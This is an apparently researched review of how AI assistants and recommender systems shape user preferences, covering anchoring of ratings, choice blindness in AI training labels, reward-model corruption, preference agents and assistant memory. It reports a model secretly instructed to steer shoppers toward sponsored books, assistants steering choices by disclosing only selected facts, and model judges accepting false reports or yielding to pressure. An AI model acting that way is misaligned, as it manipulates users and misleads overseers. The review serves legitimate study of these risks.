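Salvi and colleagues argue that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, let independent auditors examine the instructions given to models, or restrict particular techniques. European law became relevant to ChatGPT's ads in August 2026, when the ads reached 31 European countries, including Germany and France (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

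Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans several AI practices, including the use of subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. This ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

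Hidden persuasion in the book experiment would meet some of these conditions. The model had instructions to conceal its aim, which is deceptive, and at least 14% of people chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen another. A lawyer could still dispute whether a slanted description appreciably impairs an informed decision when all five books are on display. The persuasion would almost certainly not meet the condition of significant harm, because at worst a reader got a free novel they didn't much like. The same technique could meet that condition if the assistant were selling loans or medical treatments.

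The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Werner and colleagues' statement that the Act explicitly excludes advertising is therefore too broad. Undisclosed steering might not count as such a practice. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, so it is probably more useful against hidden steering in everyday shopping.

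The preamble also says that harm can accumulate over time. This matters for the preference loop, in which one trivial purchase may shape hundreds of later recommendations. A regulator would still have to show that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is the same test that defines agent-shaped feedback. Salvi and colleagues could show this for a group because they randomly assigned people to different versions of the shop. A single customer has only her own purchase history, and usually only the company that runs the assistant can make that comparison.

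## Ratings that follow the suggestion: anchoring and choice blindness

A bookshop should learn more from a customer's opinion of a novel she has finished than from her decision to buy it, because the sales pitch should matter less once she has read the book. Recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs and products on most large sites, depend on this. They collect ratings after people have watched or used something, and their designers usually assume that the rating reflects the experience and is unaffected by the earlier recommendation.

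### A predicted rating moves the real one

Anchoring is people's tendency to make judgements close to a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Most experiments on anchoring used questions with a right answer, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments to test whether anchoring also affects matters of taste (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013).

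In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from one to five stars, with half-stars allowed. Most also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had made it up, and it was always 1.5 or 4.5 stars. People who saw the low rating before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48. A control group who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect.

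Other participants saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, and their ratings differed by almost as much (2.88 against 3.43). The prediction seems to have influenced people while they were choosing a rating, since it can't have worked mainly by changing how they watched. Two viewers could therefore enjoy a show equally and still rate it differently.

Trust may matter too. When the screen described the system as being in early development and its prediction as tentative, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 stars to 0.25, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the system seems as well as to the number it predicts. But each group had only about 30 people, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the difference between the two gaps could also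 be due to chance.

The second experiment used a working recommender system. Its 197 participants first rated shows they knew, and the software predicted how they would rate one they had never seen. They saw that prediction unaltered, raised by 1.5 stars or lowered by 1.5 stars, or saw no prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the software's actual prediction when the displayed figure was inflated and 0.12 stars below it when the figure was deflated. Showing the unaltered prediction gave almost the same result as showing none (0.13 and 0.14 stars above, respectively). This suggests that an accurate system distorts ratings very little, but that users partly copy a system's errors into their ratings.

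In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers shifted the predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 stars in either direction. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of shift, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between the shift and a participant's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the shift closely while a few tended to move in the opposite direction.

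Dan Cosley and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2003, when people re-rated films they had already seen. Poor memory could explain that result but not the later ones, because those participants rated the show or joke as soon as it was over. According to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the summary of a talk at a Dutch management institute, displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay.

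None of these participants talked to an agent. If an assistant asks a traveller how she enjoyed her "lovely central hotel", the anchor is verbal, and it may affect her rating differently from a number on a screen.

### When the system marks its own work

Companies use ratings to check how good their predictions are and to train the next version of the system. Anchoring interferes with both. As a simplified model, suppose a rating moves a fixed share k of the way from the user's own opinion towards the number on the screen:

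submitted rating = own rating + k × (displayed rating − own rating)

With k at 0.35, the average from the joke experiment, a viewer who would have given a show 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4.5 submits about 3.5. The prediction was off by 1.5 stars, but the company measures an error of about 1. The measured error is 65% of the real one, whatever the size of the mistake. The system therefore looks more accurate than it is, because its predictions influenced the ratings used to check them.

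The 3.5 then goes into the training data as the viewer's taste. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) call this effect preference pollution, a term they reserve for effects that occur after someone has watched or used the item. A recommendation is supposed to influence what people choose, but designers do not expect it to influence how they rate it afterward.

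*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2024) simulated many rounds of this process. The system's predictions became less accurate over time, and the simulated users ended up with items that were less varied and suited them less well. Larger biases did disproportionately more damage. The effect was greater for less popular items, probably because they have fewer ratings to dilute a distorted one. A 2022 working version of the paper adds that somebody who deliberately altered the predictions for a few items, even briefly, could have a long-lasting effect on what users consumed. These results depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated users to behave.

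In principle, a company could undo the distortion by running the formula backwards:

own rating = (submitted rating − k × displayed rating) / (1 − k)

If a user submits a rating of 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, correcting for the prediction's influence might put her real opinion at about 3. But the correction requires knowing which prediction she saw and how strongly it affected her. If she is one of the people who ignore predictions, 3.5 was her real opinion and the correction makes the record wrong. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that adjusts ratings already known to be biased. Zhou and colleagues found that a history of ratings alone is unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, and the two methods they propose use further information that a platform would have to collect.

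This bias is also hard to prevent. Adomavicius et al. (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating, and users' ratings still drifted toward the altered predictions. Sites show predictions to help people choose, but they could hide them from a random sample of users and use that sample's ratings to estimate how other users would have rated items without seeing a prediction.

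### Choosing one answer and defending the other

Anchoring moves a rating by a fraction of a star. Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has replaced your choice with its opposite. In the original experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

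Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied this method to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 requests from a public Anthropic dataset, saw two AI responses to each request side by side, and chose the better one. After half of these choices, participants saw a new page with a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better.

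In four trials per participant, the page displayed the response they had rejected. It had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 trials, so 91% of the swaps went unchallenged. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected.

One participant, asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, had chosen a response about the planet Venus. The page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu sorted all 200 explanations by the response they seemed to describe.

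| Explanation | What the participant wrote about | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The page showed the wrong response | 18 (9%) |
| Recall | Details found in the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Accepted | Details found in the substituted response | 42 (21%) |
| Generic | Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |

Language models sorted the explanations without knowing which trials counted as detected, and Wu checked their classifications by hand. A further review moved 13 explanations out of the accepted group or between groups, which indicates how firm the boundaries are. It is much easier to judge whether someone objected, and the raters agreed on that in every case.

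A sample of 50 is enough to show that people often let such swaps pass. Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, should be a little wider because it treats four trials by one person as if they came from four people. The sample doesn't show how often professional annotators would miss a swap, particularly on platforms that keep both responses on the screen. The rule for choosing pairs excluded only those with nearly identical wording, so some swaps may have been hard to spot.

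### Whether the original label survives

In ordinary annotation, the annotator clicks on response A and the platform stores A without swapping it. If she later fails to notice a false report of her choice, the stored label doesn't change. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong. Wu argues that an annotator who notices a swap and keeps quiet leaves the same corrupted label as one who misses it, but that applies only when something has altered the label after the click.

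Wu describes a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI responses and ratings. Correcting the ratings changed which response was preferred in nearly half the examples. People discovered the error only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Another possibility is that participants stopped paying attention once they had chosen. The recall group fits this explanation well. In about a third of the trials, people kept their original preference and gave reasons that matched it, perhaps because they hardly looked at the new page. The generic explanations are open to almost any interpretation. Only the accepted group, 21% of trials, provides evidence that the substituted response changed people's preferences, and even these people may just have been describing the text in front of them.

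Wu reports that explanations after an unnoticed swap were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so people were no more careless on those pages than on others, but they may have been careless throughout. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The dataset's own researchers and annotators agreed 63% of the time. If participants chose without much thought, their clicks were poor evidence of what they preferred, even though the platform stored them correctly.

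A person's preference can change afterwards even if the original label is intact. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given a face they hadn't chosen tended to favour it in later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. He did not ask his own participants to choose again, so his study can't show whether the same happens with AI responses.

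The swap is the part of the experiment that could realistically happen with a conversational agent, because assistants routinely tell users what they have said they like. If the traveller's assistant mentions that she prefers central hotels and she does not object, it may treat her silence as confirmation. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so even a user who notices a mistake may not object at the time.

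### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu's next experiment measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He took the full Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and reversed between 0% and 50% of its labels at random. He then trained two types of reward model on each version: DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million adjustable weights, and Gemma, with 2 billion. He tested them on 8,552 comparisons whose labels he had not changed.

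He measured pairwise accuracy and the reward margin. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. When half the labels are flipped, the data contain no information about preferences, so both measures should fall sharply.

DeBERTa's margin fell to half its original size when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's did when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy barely changed when few labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry rule explains why. For a case where 90% of raters prefer response A, the middle columns of this table give the share of labels that still favour A after random flips and the difference in scores that fits that share. The last column gives the accuracy that DeBERTa actually lost.

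| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Fitted difference | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

When 20% of the labels are wrong, the fitted difference between the two responses' scores has already halved. Response A still scores higher until half the labels are wrong, so checking only which response scores higher reveals little of the problem.

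If every margin between responses shrank by half, the best response would still rank first. But the reward model's own errors may not shrink with the margins, and they reverse more rankings as the margins get smaller. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point because about 5% of pairs went from wrong to right, largely offsetting the roughly 6% that went from right to wrong. Some reversals would probably occur between any two training runs.

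Wu's statistical tests picked up even 10% corruption when he compared several trained models with models trained on clean labels. Developers could detect the damage the same way, unless their company has never had clean labels.

The two thresholds are hard to apply to commercial systems. Commercial reward models are usually much larger, and the larger of Wu's two models tolerated about twice as many errors. On the other hand, Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were unreliable before he flipped any.

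### Flips on close calls

Random flips are a mild test, because influence on raters is unlikely to be random. Jones and colleagues found that people without a firm view were the easiest to persuade. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of labels selectively, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest margins.

Flipping the labels on close calls nearly destroyed the signal in both types of model, while flipping those on clear cases left most of it in place. After the close-call flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean version, compared with 23% after flips on clear cases. The 40% was close to the 44% that resulted from flipping half of all labels at random.

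Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. The training penalty makes this plausible, because a comparison's effect on the model's weights depends on 1 minus the probability the model already gives to the label. This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 0.05 when it gives the label a 95% chance, so a correct label has about ten times the effect on a close call.

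This can only be part of the explanation, because a flipped label on a clear case also has a strong effect, in the wrong direction. Presumably the remaining comparisons contain many of the same obvious differences, such as a polite response against a rude one, and their correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. Fewer comparisons may contain the finer distinctions that decide close cases, so there would be few correct labels to offset consistently wrong ones. Wu did not test this.

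His evidence that weak preferences are easier to overwrite comes from language models acting as judges, and he does not report the same comparison for his 50 participants. If people behave similarly, an agent would mainly influence the labels where errors do the most harm. An assistant's confident tone could easily sway a rater's choice between two decent answers, but it would rarely make a rater prefer a useless answer to a good one.

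### Picking the best of 64 responses

A damaged reward model matters only if it leads to worse responses. Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether it does. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a request and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests and had each corrupted reward model choose from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen responses.

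With the original labels, choosing from more responses raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so the reward model's pick was no better than a random one. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement. The scores rise because the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure.

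The reward model trained on half-flipped labels tended to give longer responses higher scores (rank correlation 0.39), so its scores were not random. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also make readers more confident, so a model that favors longer responses could please the people who check its work.

The judge in this test was another reward model, trained on imperfect labels. The test therefore measures how far selection departs from the original labels, not from what people want. Wu also did not train a language model on the corrupted scores. Developers do this in practice, and it could make the problem larger.

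Replacing human raters with language models brings different weaknesses. Wu told fifteen models, most of them small or now outdated, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected him, while the other six accepted the false report in 4% to 33% of cases. When he removed the models' written reasons from the conversation, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, and in one it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. When he openly pressed the models to reconsider, they gave in far more often, at a median rate of 91%.

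### Asking the same question twice

Wu's experiments do not distinguish people who hold a preference from people who improvise an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to do this by checking whether an answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A developer can repeat a question weeks later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask about another case that involves the same value. Answers range from non-attitudes, which come from people who have no view at all, to genuine preferences. The more of these changes an answer stays the same through, the closer it is to a genuine preference.

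They applied the idea to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses from 0 to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A plain exchange of hellos, rated 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A view that depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 32% |
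| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a faulty question | A reply that only repeated the request, rated 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues would leave out or give less weight to the non-attitudes, improve the questions behind constructed preferences, fix faulty questions, and train on the rest. The percentages describe only ratings that had already changed, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. The categories also depend partly on the content being rated. The researchers assume nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent rating of one is a non-attitude almost by definition.

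A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This test used only three pairs of requests.

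Inattention probably explains some of these cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that explanation for the reply that only repeated the request. They argue that it can't explain most of them, because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. The inconsistencies also varied with the wording and topic, whereas carelessness should affect all topics about equally. Age, politics, personality and similar traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen such people out in advance.

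Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. The consistent half was not necessarily right, because someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and people with ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

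Consistency tests also can't show whether a stable preference came from the user or from the agent's influence. Suppose the traveller's assistant asks her again after a month, this time listing the river hotel first. If she now picks the river, her earlier answer was probably improvised, and the assistant should delete its note. If she picks the centre again, her preference is stable, but that may be because the assistant thoroughly persuaded her the first time.

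## Agents built with the people they represent

A more direct way to check a preference record is to show it to the person it describes and let them correct it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom. Each helped build a preference agent, an AI system that answers questions for one person and might later act for them, for instance by switching them to a cheaper electricity tariff. Fell chose household energy as the topic partly because few people have settled views on it, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form one.

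### From a survey to an agent

Participants completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description that addressed the participant as "you". In a video interview of up to an hour, participants then read the description and told Fell what to change. They added more than they corrected. One woman wanted to add that she would rather be cold than give up beautiful windows, and a man wanted to add that he had a health condition that could make turning his heating down risky. Many of the corrections toned down praise.

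Next, to test the agent, the participant answered a question about energy aloud and then saw the agent's answer to the same question. One question was whether suppliers should be allowed to cut bills by a third for households that accept a supply too weak to run a cooker or a kettle on winter evenings. If the two answers differed substantially, GPT-5 revised the description using both answers and the participant's comments on the difference. The agent then answered the question again.

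Success on this second attempt proves little, because the description now included the participant's views on the question being tested. Agents kept supporting a social tariff (cheaper energy for households on certain benefits) until their descriptions explicitly stated that the participant preferred other kinds of help. Fell warns that adding such detail may fit an agent to the test questions without improving its answers to other questions.

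The final survey contained five new scenarios set in 2035, which the agents answered separately. At the end, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. None had seen how their agent answered the new scenarios.

### Agreement on the new scenarios

Some agents took the same side as the person they represented throughout, while others took the opposite side almost every time. There was only one case where one was strongly in favour and the other strongly against. Agents never chose "neither support nor oppose", as people sometimes did, and were more likely to choose a "strongly" option. The agents' answers also resembled one another. When a scenario called for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' stayed near the middle of the scale.

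A proposal about electric cars shows how an agent can go wrong. To help avoid blackouts, all electric cars would charge 25% more slowly during long periods of low renewable generation. Participants who opposed the proposal worried that they might need their car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the descriptions didn't mention them, and agents that lacked such details tended to rely on the person's "core values". Whenever a person and an agent disagreed, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. This pattern may just be another effect of the agents' similarity, because if nearly all of them supported the proposal, there were few who could have opposed it when their person was in favour. No participant could have noticed the pattern, since each saw only one agent.

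Agreement between agents and the people they represented was high on scenarios where the people agreed with each other. Suppose 11 of 12 people oppose a plan. Twelve identical agents that all oppose it will match 11 of them without using their descriptions. If the people are split six and six, the same agents will match only six. High agreement on a one-sided question is no evidence that an agent reflects its person's individual views.

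Larger studies have measured how much personal information improves agents' accuracy. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. An agent that knew nothing about a participant predicted 65% of their choices on 13 new pairs. An agent given the participant's instructions predicted 71%, and one given their earlier choices predicted 74%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise reports only a modest gain in accuracy from detailed personal data, and no significant gain over basic demographic facts. Those agents' answers also varied less than people's did.

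Fell suggests two causes for the similarity. The text that models learn from may associate caring about fairness so closely with supporting social tariffs that a short description of a participant cannot override the association. Later training may also favour balanced but decisive answers. His template may have contributed too, because it built each description around the three or four values the participant endorsed most, and many people endorse the same ones.

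Some of the disagreement may also reflect people's own inconsistency, which Fell did not measure. A fairer score divides the agent's agreement with a person by her agreement with herself:

relative accuracy = share of answers the agent matches / share of answers the person repeats

If someone repeats 80% of her answers when asked again and her agent matches 69% of her answers, the agent's relative accuracy is 86% (69 divided by 80). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a relative accuracy of 86% for an earlier project that built agents from interviews and tested them on a general social survey.

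One agent made a mistake that is harder to blame on the participant it represented. The participant had opposed social tariffs in the interview, and the revised description recorded this. In the final survey, the agent opposed a new social tariff proposal, but the participant was neutral about it. The agent had turned one answer into a general rule, much as the traveller's assistant turned one booking into "prefers central hotels".

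The study is qualitative. Fell picked the 12 participants for variety, so they don't represent any wider population, and he ran no statistical tests. He gives the counts to illustrate patterns and cautions against using them to estimate how common overtrust is or how large its effects are.

### Three ways to reach agreement

A person and an agent can come to agree because the agent changes its answers, the person changes their mind, or both. In one case, a participant corrected an agent about social tariffs and the agent changed its answer. A shift in the person's view is harder to spot, because people who change their minds may feel that the agent understood them all along.

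Four participants called an agent's answer "better". Sometimes they meant the wording, as when one woman said the agent had put everything much more succinctly than she had. In other cases the opinion itself changed. A man who opposed automatic control of household appliances realised, after reading his agent's answer, that his objection was to control by a third party. He would be happy to manage his energy use himself with smart controls.

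Another participant thought that a social tariff should charge more at busy times to discourage people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they use electricity. The participant conceded that higher charges would make things a lot harder for those households, and said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent was therefore wrong when judged against the participant's first statement, but almost perfect according to their later verdict.

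These changes are visible only because participants had to answer before they saw the agent's version. An ordinary assistant would probably draft an answer and ask the user to approve it, and the draft could influence whether the user approves. Something similar could have happened in the interviews, because the revisions drew on comments participants made after reading the agent's answer. It is also unclear how long participants held the views they adopted, because the final survey used different questions.

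### Why participants trusted their agents

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and proposes several explanations for it. The table lists the four main explanations, each with a comparison that could test it.

| Explanation | What happened in the study | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests ended in success | Revision continued until most participants saw a good match | End some interviews before any revision |
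| The Barnum effect, or accepting general statements as personal | Descriptions were mostly favourable, and agents appealed to broad principles | Give some participants another person's agent |
| Attachment to one's own creation | Every participant edited the agent | Give some participants an agent they had no part in |
| Wanting to look good | Agents raised social concerns that participants had not mentioned | Vary whether the agent's reasons sound generous or selfish |

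The study included none of these comparisons. All 12 participants went through the same process, so the study can't separate the explanations or show that taking part increased trust at all. The first explanation has a firmer basis than the others because it follows partly from the procedure. Participants had mostly seen their agents succeed on questions they had discussed and had no information about other questions, so a high rating was reasonable. Two interviews also fit this explanation. One participant rated the agent at about 75% and rejected what it had said in "the last little bit", and another complained that it had gone off on a tangent on the second question. Both were among the four whose verdicts Fell did not class as positive, but their agents may simply have been worse.

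*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) offers outside evidence for the Barnum effect. Participants received fictitious predictions about themselves, supposedly from an AI, and judged positive predictions to be more valid and more personal. This finding fits the energy study, where the descriptions were flattering, although several participants there objected to the flattery.

Evidence on attachment is mixed. Some people interviewed for *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) felt more attached to an AI companion after customising it. The study also warns of "pseudo-autonomy", in which users feel they are shaping an AI whose provider still controls much of its behaviour. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) made the kind of comparison that the energy study lacked, using AI-generated apps for habits such as walking more. All 300 participants chose a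 goal, and 240 received a generated app. The researchers randomly varied whether the app drew on the participant's interests and whether the participant could request changes.

People felt more ownership of apps that drew on their interests, by 0.42 standard deviations, than of apps that neither drew on their interests nor let them request changes. Letting people request changes had no detectable effect by itself, and with both features together the gain in ownership was no longer detectable. If this carries over to preference agents, recognising oneself in the result may matter more than having edited it. However, the comparison was exploratory. Editing was also frustrating, because each request produced a whole new app and could undo an earlier change, and this frustration may have hidden a benefit.

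People can misjudge an agent even without an interview that builds their confidence. Ellis and Huang let participants choose between an agent given their written instructions and one given their past choices to act for them, with real money at stake. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

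Participants in the energy study preferred to start with an agent that gave advice and acted only with permission, so they could catch mistakes. But many liked the idea of an agent because they had little time for tariffs, so they may not check its advice closely. Fell suggests telling users which kinds of decision the agent has not been tested on, or limiting it to those where its choices have matched theirs well. He also suggests presenting it as an adviser who knows the user, since people may be more critical of an adviser than of a copy of themselves.

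### The case for helping people form preferences

The man who discovered what he disliked about automatic control may have been better off for it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that agents should deliberately help users make such discoveries. Most agents assume that users know what they want and only need to be asked. But someone buying her first pair of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so she can't answer a question about it and may not recognise the right boots even if the agent finds them. An agent that stays neutral by only asking questions leaves her to choose on size, price and colour.

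The help a clothes shopper needs to state her preferences depends on the feature. She can state a budget if asked. For other features, such as a neckline, she may need to see examples before she knows what she likes. For technical features, such as fabric, she may need someone to explain the difference between two options. People can need different kinds of help with the same feature.

To test this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The sample was small, mostly young and recruited by word of mouth. Any written answer counted as a preference, and nobody answered twice, so some preferences may have been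 improvised.

The researchers then built a benchmark in which AI agents recommend clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers. Each shopper has a hidden target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly, and begins with only a few of the preferences that would identify it. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the target 94.3% of the time when it received all their preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help them develop those preferences. No agent that had to help shoppers develop their preferences exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas.

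The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features. When the researchers replaced the agents' short product descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The bookshop's assistant, by contrast, gave flat descriptions of the books it was not promoting.

### Telling help from steering

The benchmark provides little evidence about steering, because the simulated shoppers' tastes are fixed and the agent can only affect which of them a shopper discovers. A shopper whose target is a wool sweater will want wool as soon as she learns that material matters, no matter how warmly the agent praises polyester.

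Even then, the assistant can influence the choice through which facts it mentions. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon would care equally about five things if she knew everything relevant. The river hotel is better on quiet, price and breakfast, and the central hotel is better on walking distance and its roof terrace. If the assistant explains all five, she chooses the river hotel because it is better on three of them. If it tells her only about walking distance and the terrace, she chooses the central hotel, although everything she has learned is true. The benchmark would count this as a failure because its designers know the target, but a real traveller has no hidden target to compare with her choice.

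One sign that an agent has helped is that the user becomes better able to overrule it. In the simulations, shoppers with complete product information and fully developed preferences found the target more often than the agent ranked it first. A traveller helped in this way should be able to explain when she would choose the river hotel, and to pick well from a list that another assistant wrote.

To look for steering more directly, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the plan for slower car charging with an agent that favours it, one that opposes it, or one that explains both sides. If the agents steer people, answers should depend on which agent they talked to, whereas if the agents help people form preferences, answers should come to depend more on people's circumstances, such as whether they might have to drive to a sick relative at night. A general shift in one direction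 would not prove steering, because an important fact can rightly change many people's minds. But such a fact should have much the same effect when an agent that takes no side explains it.

The agent seems more likely to have helped the man who objected to third-party control, since its answer made his objection more precise and left him free to reject outside control. Its effect on the participant who had complained about people watching television is harder to judge. The agent may have raised a consideration that this person would always have cared about, or offered a more generous opinion that was pleasant to agree with. We can't tell which from the interview, because nobody heard the same question from an agent that took the other side.

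## What assistants store in memory, and how companies plant entries there

The participants in Fell's study read the description their agent relied on and told him what to change. Ordinary assistants write their own notes about a user, often during conversations about something else, and users rarely ask for these notes.

### From a remark to a stored note

An assistant's memory is text about the user that the system keeps after a conversation ends. Storing a note does not change the language model itself. In the usual process, which *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes, the system extracts and stores information from a conversation. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before answering. This is how the traveller's note from Lisbon reaches the conversation about Vienna.

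Products differ in the details. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can extract notes after each message, while Claude does so at the end of a session. Many assistants also skip the retrieval step and load every note at the start of each conversation:

prompt = all stored notes + new request

The notes go into the system prompt, where developers also put their instructions. Notes can come from sources other than conversations, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among them.

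A note can record what a user said or state a conclusion about her. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) call the first a memory and the second an inference. In their example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. Her request for leave is a memory, but anything the system concludes about her health or her relationship with her manager is an inference, because she mentioned neither. Likewise, "booked a central hotel in Lisbon" is a memory and "prefers central hotels" is an inference, although both might appear in the same list of notes.

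Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and others were correct but participants didn't want the system to know or reveal them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the assistant's own company using them.

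### Who decides what to remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested them under European data-protection law and donated them to research. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in total. To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". They found such words in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted.

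Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share among 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of 7,051 memory updates, 95.36% were automatic. Their search for requests covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. However, both studies relied on word lists, which can miss a request such as "from now on, keep your answers short", so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher.

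Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the entries and found that 52% described the user's mental life. Of these, 73% (about 38% of all entries) contained a desire, a category that included preferences, wishes and goals.

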